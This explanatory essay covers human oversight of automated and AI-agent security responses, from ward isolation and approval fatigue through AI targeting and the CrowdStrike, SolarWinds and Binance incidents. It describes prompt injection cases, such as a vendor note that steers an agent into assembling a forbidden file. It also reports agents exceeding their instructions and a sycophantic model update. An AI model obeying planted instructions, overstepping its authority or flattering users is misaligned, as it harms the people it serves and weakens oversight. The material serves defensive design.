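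The ward computers are the hard case because nurses use them to read medication charts. Isolating the computers protects them but makes the charts unavailable. If a patient receives a double dose because the chart was missing, the harm can't be undone, even though a technician can reconnect the computer in a minute. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack on England's health service shows the danger of overreaction. The National Audit Office found disruption at more than 40 NHS trusts that the ransomware had not infected, some of which had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

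Suppose the hospital has ten wards, and over five years it faces one real attack and 60 false alarms, one a month. If the agent isolates every ward on its own, each false alarm leaves ten wards without charts for half an hour, which adds up to 300 ward-hours. If the agent waits for the analyst, who recognizes the false alarms, they cause no disruption. But in the real attack, the ten-minute delay lets the ransomware reach two wards, which then work on paper for three days. That is 144 ward-hours, so waiting is better.

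The answer depends on the numbers. Automatic isolation would lose fewer ward-hours than waiting if there were fewer than 29 false alarms in five years, or about one every two months. Even with monthly false alarms, it would lose fewer if the ransomware reached five wards in ten minutes, because waiting would then lose 360 ward-hours. Ward-hours are also a crude measure, since half an hour without charts in intensive care, with no warning, may be more dangerous than a whole day on paper with extra staff. An intruder who learned the rule could also fake the signs of ransomware to make the agent cut off the wards.

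The hospital can also make isolation less harmful. If each ward computer kept its own copy of the charts and refreshed it every 15 minutes, nurses could keep reading them while disconnected, and doctors could phone in new prescriptions. If that cut the harm of each false alarm to a tenth, 60 false alarms would cause 30 ward-hours of harm, well below the 144 from waiting. Automatically isolating the wards would then be justified, provided the copies work when the network is down, which the hospital can check in a drill.

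## Prepared actions that wait for one human click

The hospital's analyst needed ten minutes to connect and assess the situation, and that delay was the main argument for letting the agent isolate the wards on its own. Much of an analyst's work in those minutes is collecting facts, which the agent can do while the analyst is connecting. A pre-staged action is a prepared response that runs only when a person releases it. The agent investigates the alert, drafts the response, checks its preconditions (for example, that no clinical system uses the account it would disable) and then asks a person to release it. If nobody answers, the agent does not act, so this is still case-by-case authorization.

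### Where the minutes go

A person responding to an alert has to notice it, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. The numbers below are invented for an example in which an intruder has stolen an administrator's account.

| Step | Analyst alone (minutes) | With a pre-staged response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 20 | 3 |
| Decide | 5 | 1 |
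| Carry out | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 5 |

The analyst working alone finishes seven minutes after CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, while the pre-staged response finishes 24 minutes before it. Neither is fast enough for the 27-second intrusion. The first row also assumes that the analyst is awake and at a screen. If the hospital has to page someone at home, noticing might take ten minutes, and preparing the response in advance would not shorten that.

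Of the 31 minutes saved, 17 come from understanding the incident and 10 from carrying out the response. Automating the response adds little risk, because a tested script does what the analyst would have typed. Speeding up the understanding is riskier, because the analyst now reads the agent's summary of the login records instead of the records themselves. If the agent mistook a traveling administrator repairing a failed backup for a thief using the account from abroad, its summary would still be coherent, the preconditions would pass, and the analyst would have no obvious reason to refuse.

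The hospital could use some of the saved time for checking. If the analyst takes five more minutes to phone the administrator and open the original login record, the response takes ten minutes, still about a third of the average breakout time.

### What makes a click a decision

A click is a decision only if the person could reasonably have answered differently. To have that choice, the person needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, time to look at it, and a real option to refuse, and must know what approval will cause.

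Evidence is independent if the agent's mistake would not also corrupt it. A second dashboard that draws on the agent's data is not independent, and neither was the Patriot display when the computer had mislabeled a jet. A phone call and a log that the agent cannot write to are both independent.

A hospital can easily take away an analyst's option to refuse without meaning to. If clicking "no" leaves the analyst with a live intrusion and no other plan, most analysts will click "yes". The agent should also prepare a milder response, such as blocking the account's remote logins while leaving the pharmacy's jobs running. Staff will also learn to approve if the hospital investigates every refusal that let an intruder through but never an approval that cut off a ward.

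The consequences of an action can be hard to see even when every detail of the request is accurate. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

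Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of several approval screens. With a short description of the action, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5 percent. With a statement of the combined effect of those steps, built from an independent record that ignored the agent's own account, they approved 24.2 percent. The difference between the last two could be chance, because only 20 people saw each screen. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the statement of effects.

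### Approval fatigue

Those volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests were unsafe. Most people who supervise an agent see hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one, and they stop reading closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

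A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. Better evidence comes from a controlled test that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

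The testers may have been less careful than a developer at work because none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in a result that favored fewer interruptions. But neither easily explains the fall within a session. Real users also seem to tire of the requests. By June 2026, 62 percent had at some point turned off the checks or told the program to stop asking about commands.

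A pre-staged response may hold a reviewer's attention better than these requests do, because an analyst might see only one a week. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of those users must have wanted a different design, but they at least read the plan.

### Automation bias

Even a person paying full attention may defer to a machine's advice against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

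In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. The cadets did so less often. They also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. A simpler possible explanation is that the public were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 percent. If so, a hospital gets more protection from analysts who can read a login record themselves than from a course on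 the dangers of AI.

Time pressure and extra effort both seem to make people defer more to AI suggestions. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it led participants to give the AI's advice more weight, including when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An approval screen creates the same problem when "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written justification.

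### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, American planners used AI to prepare strikes on a larger scale than in any earlier war. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the tools combined intelligence, helped rank targets and built strike packages. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven, the military's main targeting software, and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". Stanley said the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that coordinating targets across the region now took hours instead of weeks. The two figures presumably measure different steps, and neither shows how long a person spent on each target.

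Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, report more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times the pace before Maven. At that pace, a single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and 50 reviewers working in parallel would have had about 72 minutes, so the time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers, which none of these accounts gives. There is some reason to think the number was small. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps with Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were working to understand the targets, and any of them might have known something missing from the file.

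Early in the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Pentagon investigators preliminarily found American forces responsible, according to a New York Times report relayed by Common Dreams. House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. If the target file was wrong, another officer approving the same file would not have saved the school, though a fresh look at the building might have.

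Task & Purpose reports that US military leaders have repeatedly said people make the final decision on strikes, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress lacks a detailed enough view to know whether a person always approves strikes.

Witnesses at a September 16 hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough because AI shortens the time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a House body, heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers but listed no Pentagon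 witness, so the testimony is better evidence of what critics fear than of how officers reviewed targets. A joint statement in the hearing record, published by Amnesty International USA, warned that fast, routine target selection can turn human review into a rubber stamp.

Small Wars Journal (2026) published a partial defense of the military's approach. Commanders already exercise judgment when they set the area, the kinds of target, the confidence required and the conditions for aborting. A last click by someone who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond may be only a formality. This argument is fair for incoming missiles, where the attacker sets the time limit, but much weaker for a planned strike on a building. A school does not move, and the side that is bombing usually chooses the pace, so taking an extra hour to check does little harm.

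A House bill takes roughly this approach. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years and would exempt missile defense. Its weakness is that a non-AI source can be as old as the AI's. Separately, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons, to software that helps select targets and plan missions.

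### Stale approvals

Facts can also change between staging and release. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes at 3:10 to cut off the machine at a certain network address, and the analyst approves at 3:40. By then the network may have given that address to a nurse's computer. If the facts behind a proposal have a 2 percent chance of changing in any minute, the proposal has a 10 percent chance of being out of date after five minutes and a 45 percent chance after thirty.

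The agent should check its preconditions again at release, and the approval should cover one exact action and expire after a few minutes. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and check again if any of them changes. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another.

A second check catches only the changes that someone thought to list, and an intruder who keeps moving can keep voiding the approval. The analyst could instead approve a condition, such as "cut off this laptop, identified by its certificate, for as long as it is contacting the malware's address". That approval stays valid through small changes, but it is a small grant of standing authority and needs an expiry time like any other.

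An AI system can also treat an approval as covering more than the user intended. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that reviews its coding agent's actions in place of the user. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had already consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

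### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. An agent preparing to isolate 12 laptops for the same reason can send one request instead of 12. But then the first laptop can't be isolated until the agent has examined all 12, and a wrong entry is easier to miss in a list. The analyst needs a way to remove one machine and approve the rest.

Ranking requests by consequence lets reviewers focus on the ones that matter. Anthropic lets its agent read files and edit the current project without review, and reserves scrutiny for actions such as running system commands and contacting outside services. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action. But actions are usually ranked one at a time, and the auditor's file shows how harmless steps can add up to a forbidden result.

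Seeded test requests are fake dangerous requests used to check whether reviewers are paying attention. If an analyst handles 1,000 requests a month and one is truly dangerous, adding 20 fakes raises the dangerous share from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent, which gives the analyst practice and a reason to read each request. The hospital can also use the fakes to measure its reviewers' error rate. It must make sure that approving a fake does nothing, and it should suspend the fakes during an attack because they take up time. Staff may also start to dismiss odd requests that are real as tests.

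Two human reviewers who each independently caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests would together catch only 25 percent, and two tired people on the same shift are not independent. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it allowed, so adding a fatigued human to the classifier raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

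The classifier still cannot replace a careful person. Willison, a software developer, notes that it let 11 percent through. In an earlier evaluation it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot use them to win approval, and a hospital should do the same.

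Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and a person should decide cases where the evidence is incomplete. That puts the analyst where judgment is most useful, but it depends on good records. When they removed some of the records and let the software block everything it could not judge, one agent completed 77 percent of legitimate tasks, down from 87 percent with no blocking.

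## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The owners had in effect given CrowdStrike standing authority to update how their machines detect attacks, so none of them approved this update. A hospital that requires human approval before its AI agent disables an account may still let a security company change the software on every laptop without asking.

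### Why customers allowed it

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer, where it looks for signs of an attack and blocks what it recognizes. CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the software, which it tests at length and sends to customers in stages. It also sends out files of detection rules, which the installed software reads. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls these files "Rapid Response Content" and stresses that they are configuration data, not code.

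The rule files exist because attackers change their methods faster than anyone can rebuild and retest the software. Suppose a criminal group starts using a new method on Monday morning and CrowdStrike has a rule against it by noon. If the rule goes out automatically, every customer has it minutes later. If each customer's IT staff test it first, some will have it on Wednesday and some never will. Intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, so a two-day delay gives them time to spread. Few customers could judge the rule anyway, since they rely on CrowdStrike's expertise.

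Cautious customers could run a slightly older version of the sensor, but that did not protect them in July. The flaw had been in the sensor since a version released in February, and CrowdStrike sent the rule files to old and new versions alike, without staging the release.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The February version added a type of rule for catching attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Each such rule has 21 fields, and each field specifies what one piece of data about an event must look like. But the sensor's code collected only 20.

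The mismatch had no effect for five months because every rule of this kind had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor doesn't need to look up a value for that field. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field.

The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to look up the 21st value. The sensor kept the values as a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. Since the list had only 20 entries, it read whatever lay just past the end, treated it as an address and tried to fetch text from there. In the crash record CrowdStrike published, that address was invalid.

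When an ordinary program makes this mistake, only that program crashes. Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can see and control almost everything on the computer. Windows responds to a memory fault there by halting the whole machine.

CrowdStrike had several chances to find the fault beforehand:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
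| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the new kind of rule | CrowdStrike ran it on one early test rule, not on each later rule |
| Earlier rules on customers' machines | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validator that inspects each rule file | It checked the rules against a definition that wrongly promised 21 values |
| Reading the list on the customer's machine | The code did not check whether it had reached the end |

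All six checks used a wildcard in the same place, so they missed the same errors, and adding more checks like them would hardly have helped. The validator was worse than useless because it passed a file that went on to crash millions of machines.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after about 78 minutes. By then it had reached 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

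Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but the others still had it on their disks. The sensor loads early in startup so that malware cannot start first. On each restart it read the file again and crashed the computer, usually before the machine could download a corrected one. Loading early makes the sensor hard to disable, which serves the "always" half of the always/never problem, but it also made the sensor hard to repair.

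To repair each crashed computer, somebody had to start it in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. At 15 minutes per computer, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours without a break for 50 technicians, not counting travel to branch offices. Microsoft published scripts to speed up the work, and CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the update. Similarly, an owner who withdraws an AI agent's authority can stop the cause of a problem long before the damage is repaired.

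The outage did far more harm than the one percent figure suggests, because large organizations that run critical services use CrowdStrike heavily. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people, and estimated its direct losses at more than $500 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Delta gave those figures in a lawsuit, so it had an incentive to estimate high. Geller, a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the total damage in the billions of dollars.

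### What kind of failure it was

The outage involved neither an attacker nor an AI agent, although an attacker who took over such an update channel would have had the same reach. The sensor behaved as a fixed automatic system, and CrowdStrike used its authority for exactly the purpose its customers intended. The case is good evidence that an honest mistake by a legitimate holder of standing authority can do enormous damage when that authority covers millions of machines at once. It is not evidence that AI agents will disobey or exceed their instructions.

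The outage also cannot show whether automatic updates do more harm than good overall, because outages are easy to see but the intrusions that fast updates prevent leave little trace.

A trial run would have helped customers much more than a request for human approval. If CrowdStrike had asked an administrator at each customer to approve the file, the administrator would have seen an accurate description of a new rule about named pipes and had no reason to refuse. Trying the file on a single computer would have exposed the problem almost at once. Delta made this argument in court, and KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* quotes the judge's summary of it. CrowdStrike's own analysis also supports it, since each affected machine crashed at the next relevant event.

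### Staged rollout and the argument for speed

CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages. A file goes first to a small group of machines, called a canary, and then to wider groups, called rings, if nothing goes wrong. At each step, staff wait and collect data on the file's effects. If a problem appears, CrowdStrike can stop the release and return to the old file. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1,000 machines and waited ten minutes, it would have had about 1,000 crashes to repair.

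CrowdStrike also now tests every new rule instead of relying on the first test of each kind, and the tests try a specific criterion in every field. The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Customers can choose when and where they receive new rules. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the most basic repair, a check that the number of fields matches the number of values, on the day of the outage.

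The drawback of staging is that machines updated later stay exposed for longer. Suppose a new attack hits 100 unprotected machines an hour. Spreading the rule over four hours could let the attack hit as many as 400 more machines, while a ten-minute pause could add about 17. A faulty file released without staging might crash 8.5 million. If a crash is as bad as an intrusion, the four-hour rollout is worthwhile when at least one file in about 21,000 would cause such a crash, and the ten-minute pause when at least one in about 500,000 would.

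An intrusion is usually much worse than a crash, since a thief may take data that nobody can get back. If it is 100 times as bad, the four-hour rollout is worthwhile only when about one file in 200 is faulty, a rate no security company would survive for long. The ten-minute pause is still worthwhile at one in 5,000. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to avoid long delays, but only a weak reason to skip a short pause. A rule against an attack that is already spreading could go through the rings in minutes, while a rule that adds a minor detection could take a day.

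Those numbers depend on the first ring revealing the fault. The July fault was easy to catch because it appeared quickly and nobody could mistake it for normal behavior. A rule that wrongly blocked the payroll program, if released in the middle of the month, would pass through every ring and do its damage on payday. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bad sign. A crashed computer sends no error report, so the release system has to treat a machine that stops responding as a failure.

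An agent's owner can also release new authority in stages. A hospital that lets its agents isolate laptops could start with 20 laptops in the finance office, then add the other offices, and finally the wards. This takes longer than it does for a rule file, because an agent may make a bad decision to isolate a laptop only during an attack or a false alarm, and the hospital might have to simulate some of these.

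### When the backup fails too

Many organizations keep a standby server in case the main one fails. This helps only if the two fail independently. If both run the same security software and receive the same faulty file in the same minute, both crash.

The same thing happened between organizations in July 2024. An airline whose computers fail can normally rebook some passengers on a competitor, but that is much harder if the competitor's or the airport's computers have failed for the same reason.

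Buying a different security product for the standby would help, though it means paying for two products and training staff on both. A cheaper remedy, which CrowdStrike's customers can now use, is to put the standby in a later ring so that the two servers never receive a new file at the same time. The standby then goes without the latest rules for a few hours, which is acceptable for a machine that mostly sits idle. Two copies of an AI agent that guard the same network could take their updates at different times for the same reason.

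### Moving security tools out of the kernel

Windows could also have limited the damage if the sensor had run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Security companies run their software in the kernel so that it can see every program start, stop malicious files before they run, and load before an attacker's software does. CrowdStrike argued in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without any kernel driver.

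Microsoft has been doing some of that work. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that a group of security companies would get a preview in July 2025 of a platform that lets antivirus software run in user mode, as ordinary applications do. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced that the platform was generally available on Windows 11. The platform reduces reliance on kernel components but does not remove them.

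If the sensor had run in user mode, the July file would probably have crashed the sensor and left the computer running. That would have been much better for an airline at check-in time, but the computer would have been unprotected, and an attacker who learned how to crash the sensor could do so on purpose. Someone still has to decide whether a machine keeps running by default when its sensor fails, just as someone has to decide what an agent does by default when it loses contact with its owner. An airport's departure screen should probably keep running, while a server that holds encryption keys perhaps should not.

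### The lawsuits

Most of the suits over the outage have failed. In January 2026, a federal court in Texas dismissed a shareholder class action alleging that CrowdStrike had made misleading statements, and the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. According to the company's quarterly filing, courts dismissed the remaining shareholder suits against its directors and officers in March and April.

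Stranded passengers also sued CrowdStrike and lost. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) reports that the trial court found their claims barred by the Airline Deregulation Act, which overrides many state-law claims related to air travel. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on May 20 with the single word "affirmed". In June the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026).

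United Airlines and its cyber insurer are in a dispute over coverage of the airline's losses from the outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer says other parties have already fully compensated the airline.

CrowdStrike's own expenses have been fairly modest. Its filings show about $196 million for the outage and related matters through April 2026, after expected insurance payments, which is well under half of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that its annual recurring revenue had grown 25 percent in a year, to $5.84 billion. A customer who grants a supplier this kind of authority should expect to bear most of the cost of a mistake, and so should set its own limits.

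Delta's suit is the main one that could decide whether CrowdStrike was careless. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrower fraud claim. The two sides were still gathering evidence in June 2026. The trespass claim bears directly on standing authority. Delta was a paying customer that had installed the sensor, but it says CrowdStrike installed the file "without its knowledge or consent", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The dispute is therefore partly over whether a general permission to protect a computer covers a particular change that the owner never saw and could not delay.

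## Other ways automatic responses become unsafe

CrowdStrike's faulty update was an honest mistake that became obvious within minutes. Attackers can also turn a defender's automatic responses against the defender, and safeguards can weaken for years without setting off an alarm. An AI agent makes both problems worse because it reads text written by strangers and its supplier can change its behavior.

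### Provoking the response

Many organizations lock an account after a few wrong passwords. An attacker who only wants to keep the staff out can trigger these locks by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

Such a response can do much more harm than the intrusion. On May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that a control-room supervisor then issued a stop-work order. Just over an hour after the discovery, all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the systems that run the pipeline, but it stayed closed for five days and thousands of gas stations ran out of fuel.

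The supervisor had standing authority to stop the line and used it reasonably, since nobody yet knew how far the intruders had got. The attackers wanted money and probably did not intend the shutdown. But the case suggests that someone who did want to stop a pipeline might only need to cause alarm in its business office. Software that shut the line down at the same sign would be even easier to trigger, because it would not check whether the sign was a trick.

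Limits on the total response, such as 20 laptops at once, also cap what an attacker can provoke. It helps if a drastic response requires evidence that an intruder in the office network can't produce, such as a fault reading from the pipeline itself. Staff should also expect attackers to try the reverse, causing so many false alarms that staff switch the response off.

To set off a fixed rule, an attacker must cause the event that triggers it. An agent also reads emails, support tickets and log entries, where an attacker can plant text that the agent may treat as evidence or even as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. A similar message could lead a defensive agent to conclude that a healthy server is infected. The six agencies want agents to weigh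 how trustworthy each source is, but an agent can misjudge this. A separate program could check that a measured event, such as a burst of failed logins, occurred before letting the agent isolate anything.

### A trusted channel in hostile hands

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service got malicious code into updates for Orion, a program that organizations used to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers of its maker, SolarWinds, installed the updates. The intruders then went deeper into the networks of roughly nine US federal agencies and 100 companies. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, which shows who issued a file but can't show whether someone tampered with it before the company signed it.

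The remedies for a faulty update would not have worked well here. The malicious code lay dormant for up to two weeks, so a trial run of ten minutes, or even a few days, would have shown nothing wrong. An administrator asked to approve the update would have seen a routine release from a familiar supplier. Refusing all updates would have left known flaws open to other attackers.

Limiting what the trusted program could reach would have done more. The US cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the malware would have been harmless on Orion servers whose firewalls blocked all outgoing connections. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after its staff asked an employee about an unfamiliar device registered to the employee's account.

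Companies often have to deliver a fix through the same channel the attacker used. In December 2025, users of the cryptocurrency wallet Trust Wallet lost about $7 million in a breach that affected one version of its browser extension. Asianet Newsable's *Binance’s CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack* (2025) reports that Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, thought an insider was most likely involved. The company told users to install the next version, so they had to trust its releases again while an insider was still suspected.

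An AI agent has more trusted channels than Orion did, because every tool it uses sends text back to the model. The six agencies warn that a tool can return arbitrary instructions this way, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A hijacked tool therefore may not need malicious code. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions. This is useful, but it controls which tools the agent calls, not what a tool returns on a given call.

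Updates to the underlying model can also change an agent's behavior, even with no attacker involved. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later explained that its automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. A defensive agent built on such a model might agree too readily with an intruder posing as the IT department. After an update, an agent should therefore have to pass tests that include requests it ought to refuse.

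### The AI tool inside Binance

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the claim. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes the company's account of the theft.

In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September a fake recruiter got another employee to run a coding "assignment" on a work computer. On October 20 the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of the wallet engineer and a colleague. The wallet engineer's machine held a token, a stored credential that lets its holder deploy software. Nine days later, working from the colleague's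 computer, the attackers used the token, and five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the hack was that the victim had AI. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the stolen credentials, did not require an AI model. The theft is therefore good evidence that a company's own AI tools can extend an intruder's reach, but only weak evidence about what AI lets attackers do.

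The tool may have followed planted text or instructions from someone using a real employee's account. Either way, it apparently helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. The six agencies call a related pattern a "confused deputy", in which a user with few privileges gets a powerful agent to do what the user could not do directly. The best protection is for the agent to act with only the permissions of whoever is asking, so that attackers who hijack an account can do no more through the agent than they could without it.

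The intruders had been on an employee's work computer since September, so Binance had at least four weeks to notice them before the theft. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the company's findings, the hackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first transfers. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all of the losses, but Binance got about $2.85 billion frozen. An automatic cap on hourly transfers from the wallets might have limited the damage, if Binance had enforced it somewhere the wallet engineers' credentials could not reach. An attacker could trigger such a cap on purpose to halt the exchange, but an hour without withdrawals would cost far less than this theft.

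### Permissions that pile up

Segal also blames an "over-broad deployment permission". Since Binance had changed the wallet engineer's credentials in June, the stolen token was presumably a new one. Replacing a credential locks out anyone who stole the old one, but it doesn't reduce what someone who steals the new one can do.

Some permissions remain after nobody needs them. The Colonial attackers got in through an old remote-access account that the company no longer intended anyone to use. Unused permissions are common because people request access when they need it but have little reason to request its removal. Removing access is also risky because a forgotten nightly job may depend on it.

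Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so the danger grows faster than the number of permissions. For example, an agent that can read payroll files and send mail outside the company can leak salaries. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. A manager who approves each permission separately may never consider most of the pairs.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. Its owner checks the permissions only when the agent starts work, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool then gains all of the agent's access, approves payments, and leaves records that look legitimate because a trusted agent made them.

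Unused permissions are riskier with an agent than with an employee. An employee may forget an old permission and never use it, but an agent usually sees a list of its tools and may try any that seem useful.

According to CyberMaterial, Britain's NCSC advises companies to give agents access for the shortest time needed, using temporary credentials that can be revoked once a task is complete. This suits routine work better than emergencies, because a permission to isolate servers could lapse a day before an attack. An owner can keep such a permission in force but set a date by which a named person must renew it, with a warning well beforehand.

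### The eight zeros

The people who work with a safeguard can also make it useless while it officially remains in place. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had put coded locks on the Minuteman missiles to prevent an unauthorized launch. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told him otherwise. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros, that every crew knew it, and that the locks became active only in 1977. By this account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock delaying an ordered one.

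The Air Force denied it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told the House Armed Services Committee such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That alone proves little, since a lock can be left at zeros and still need other digits to open. But the launch checklist had no step for entering a code before the crew turned the switch that unlocked the missiles, a step the 1978 version included. The command's official history for 1977 describes a plan to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them.

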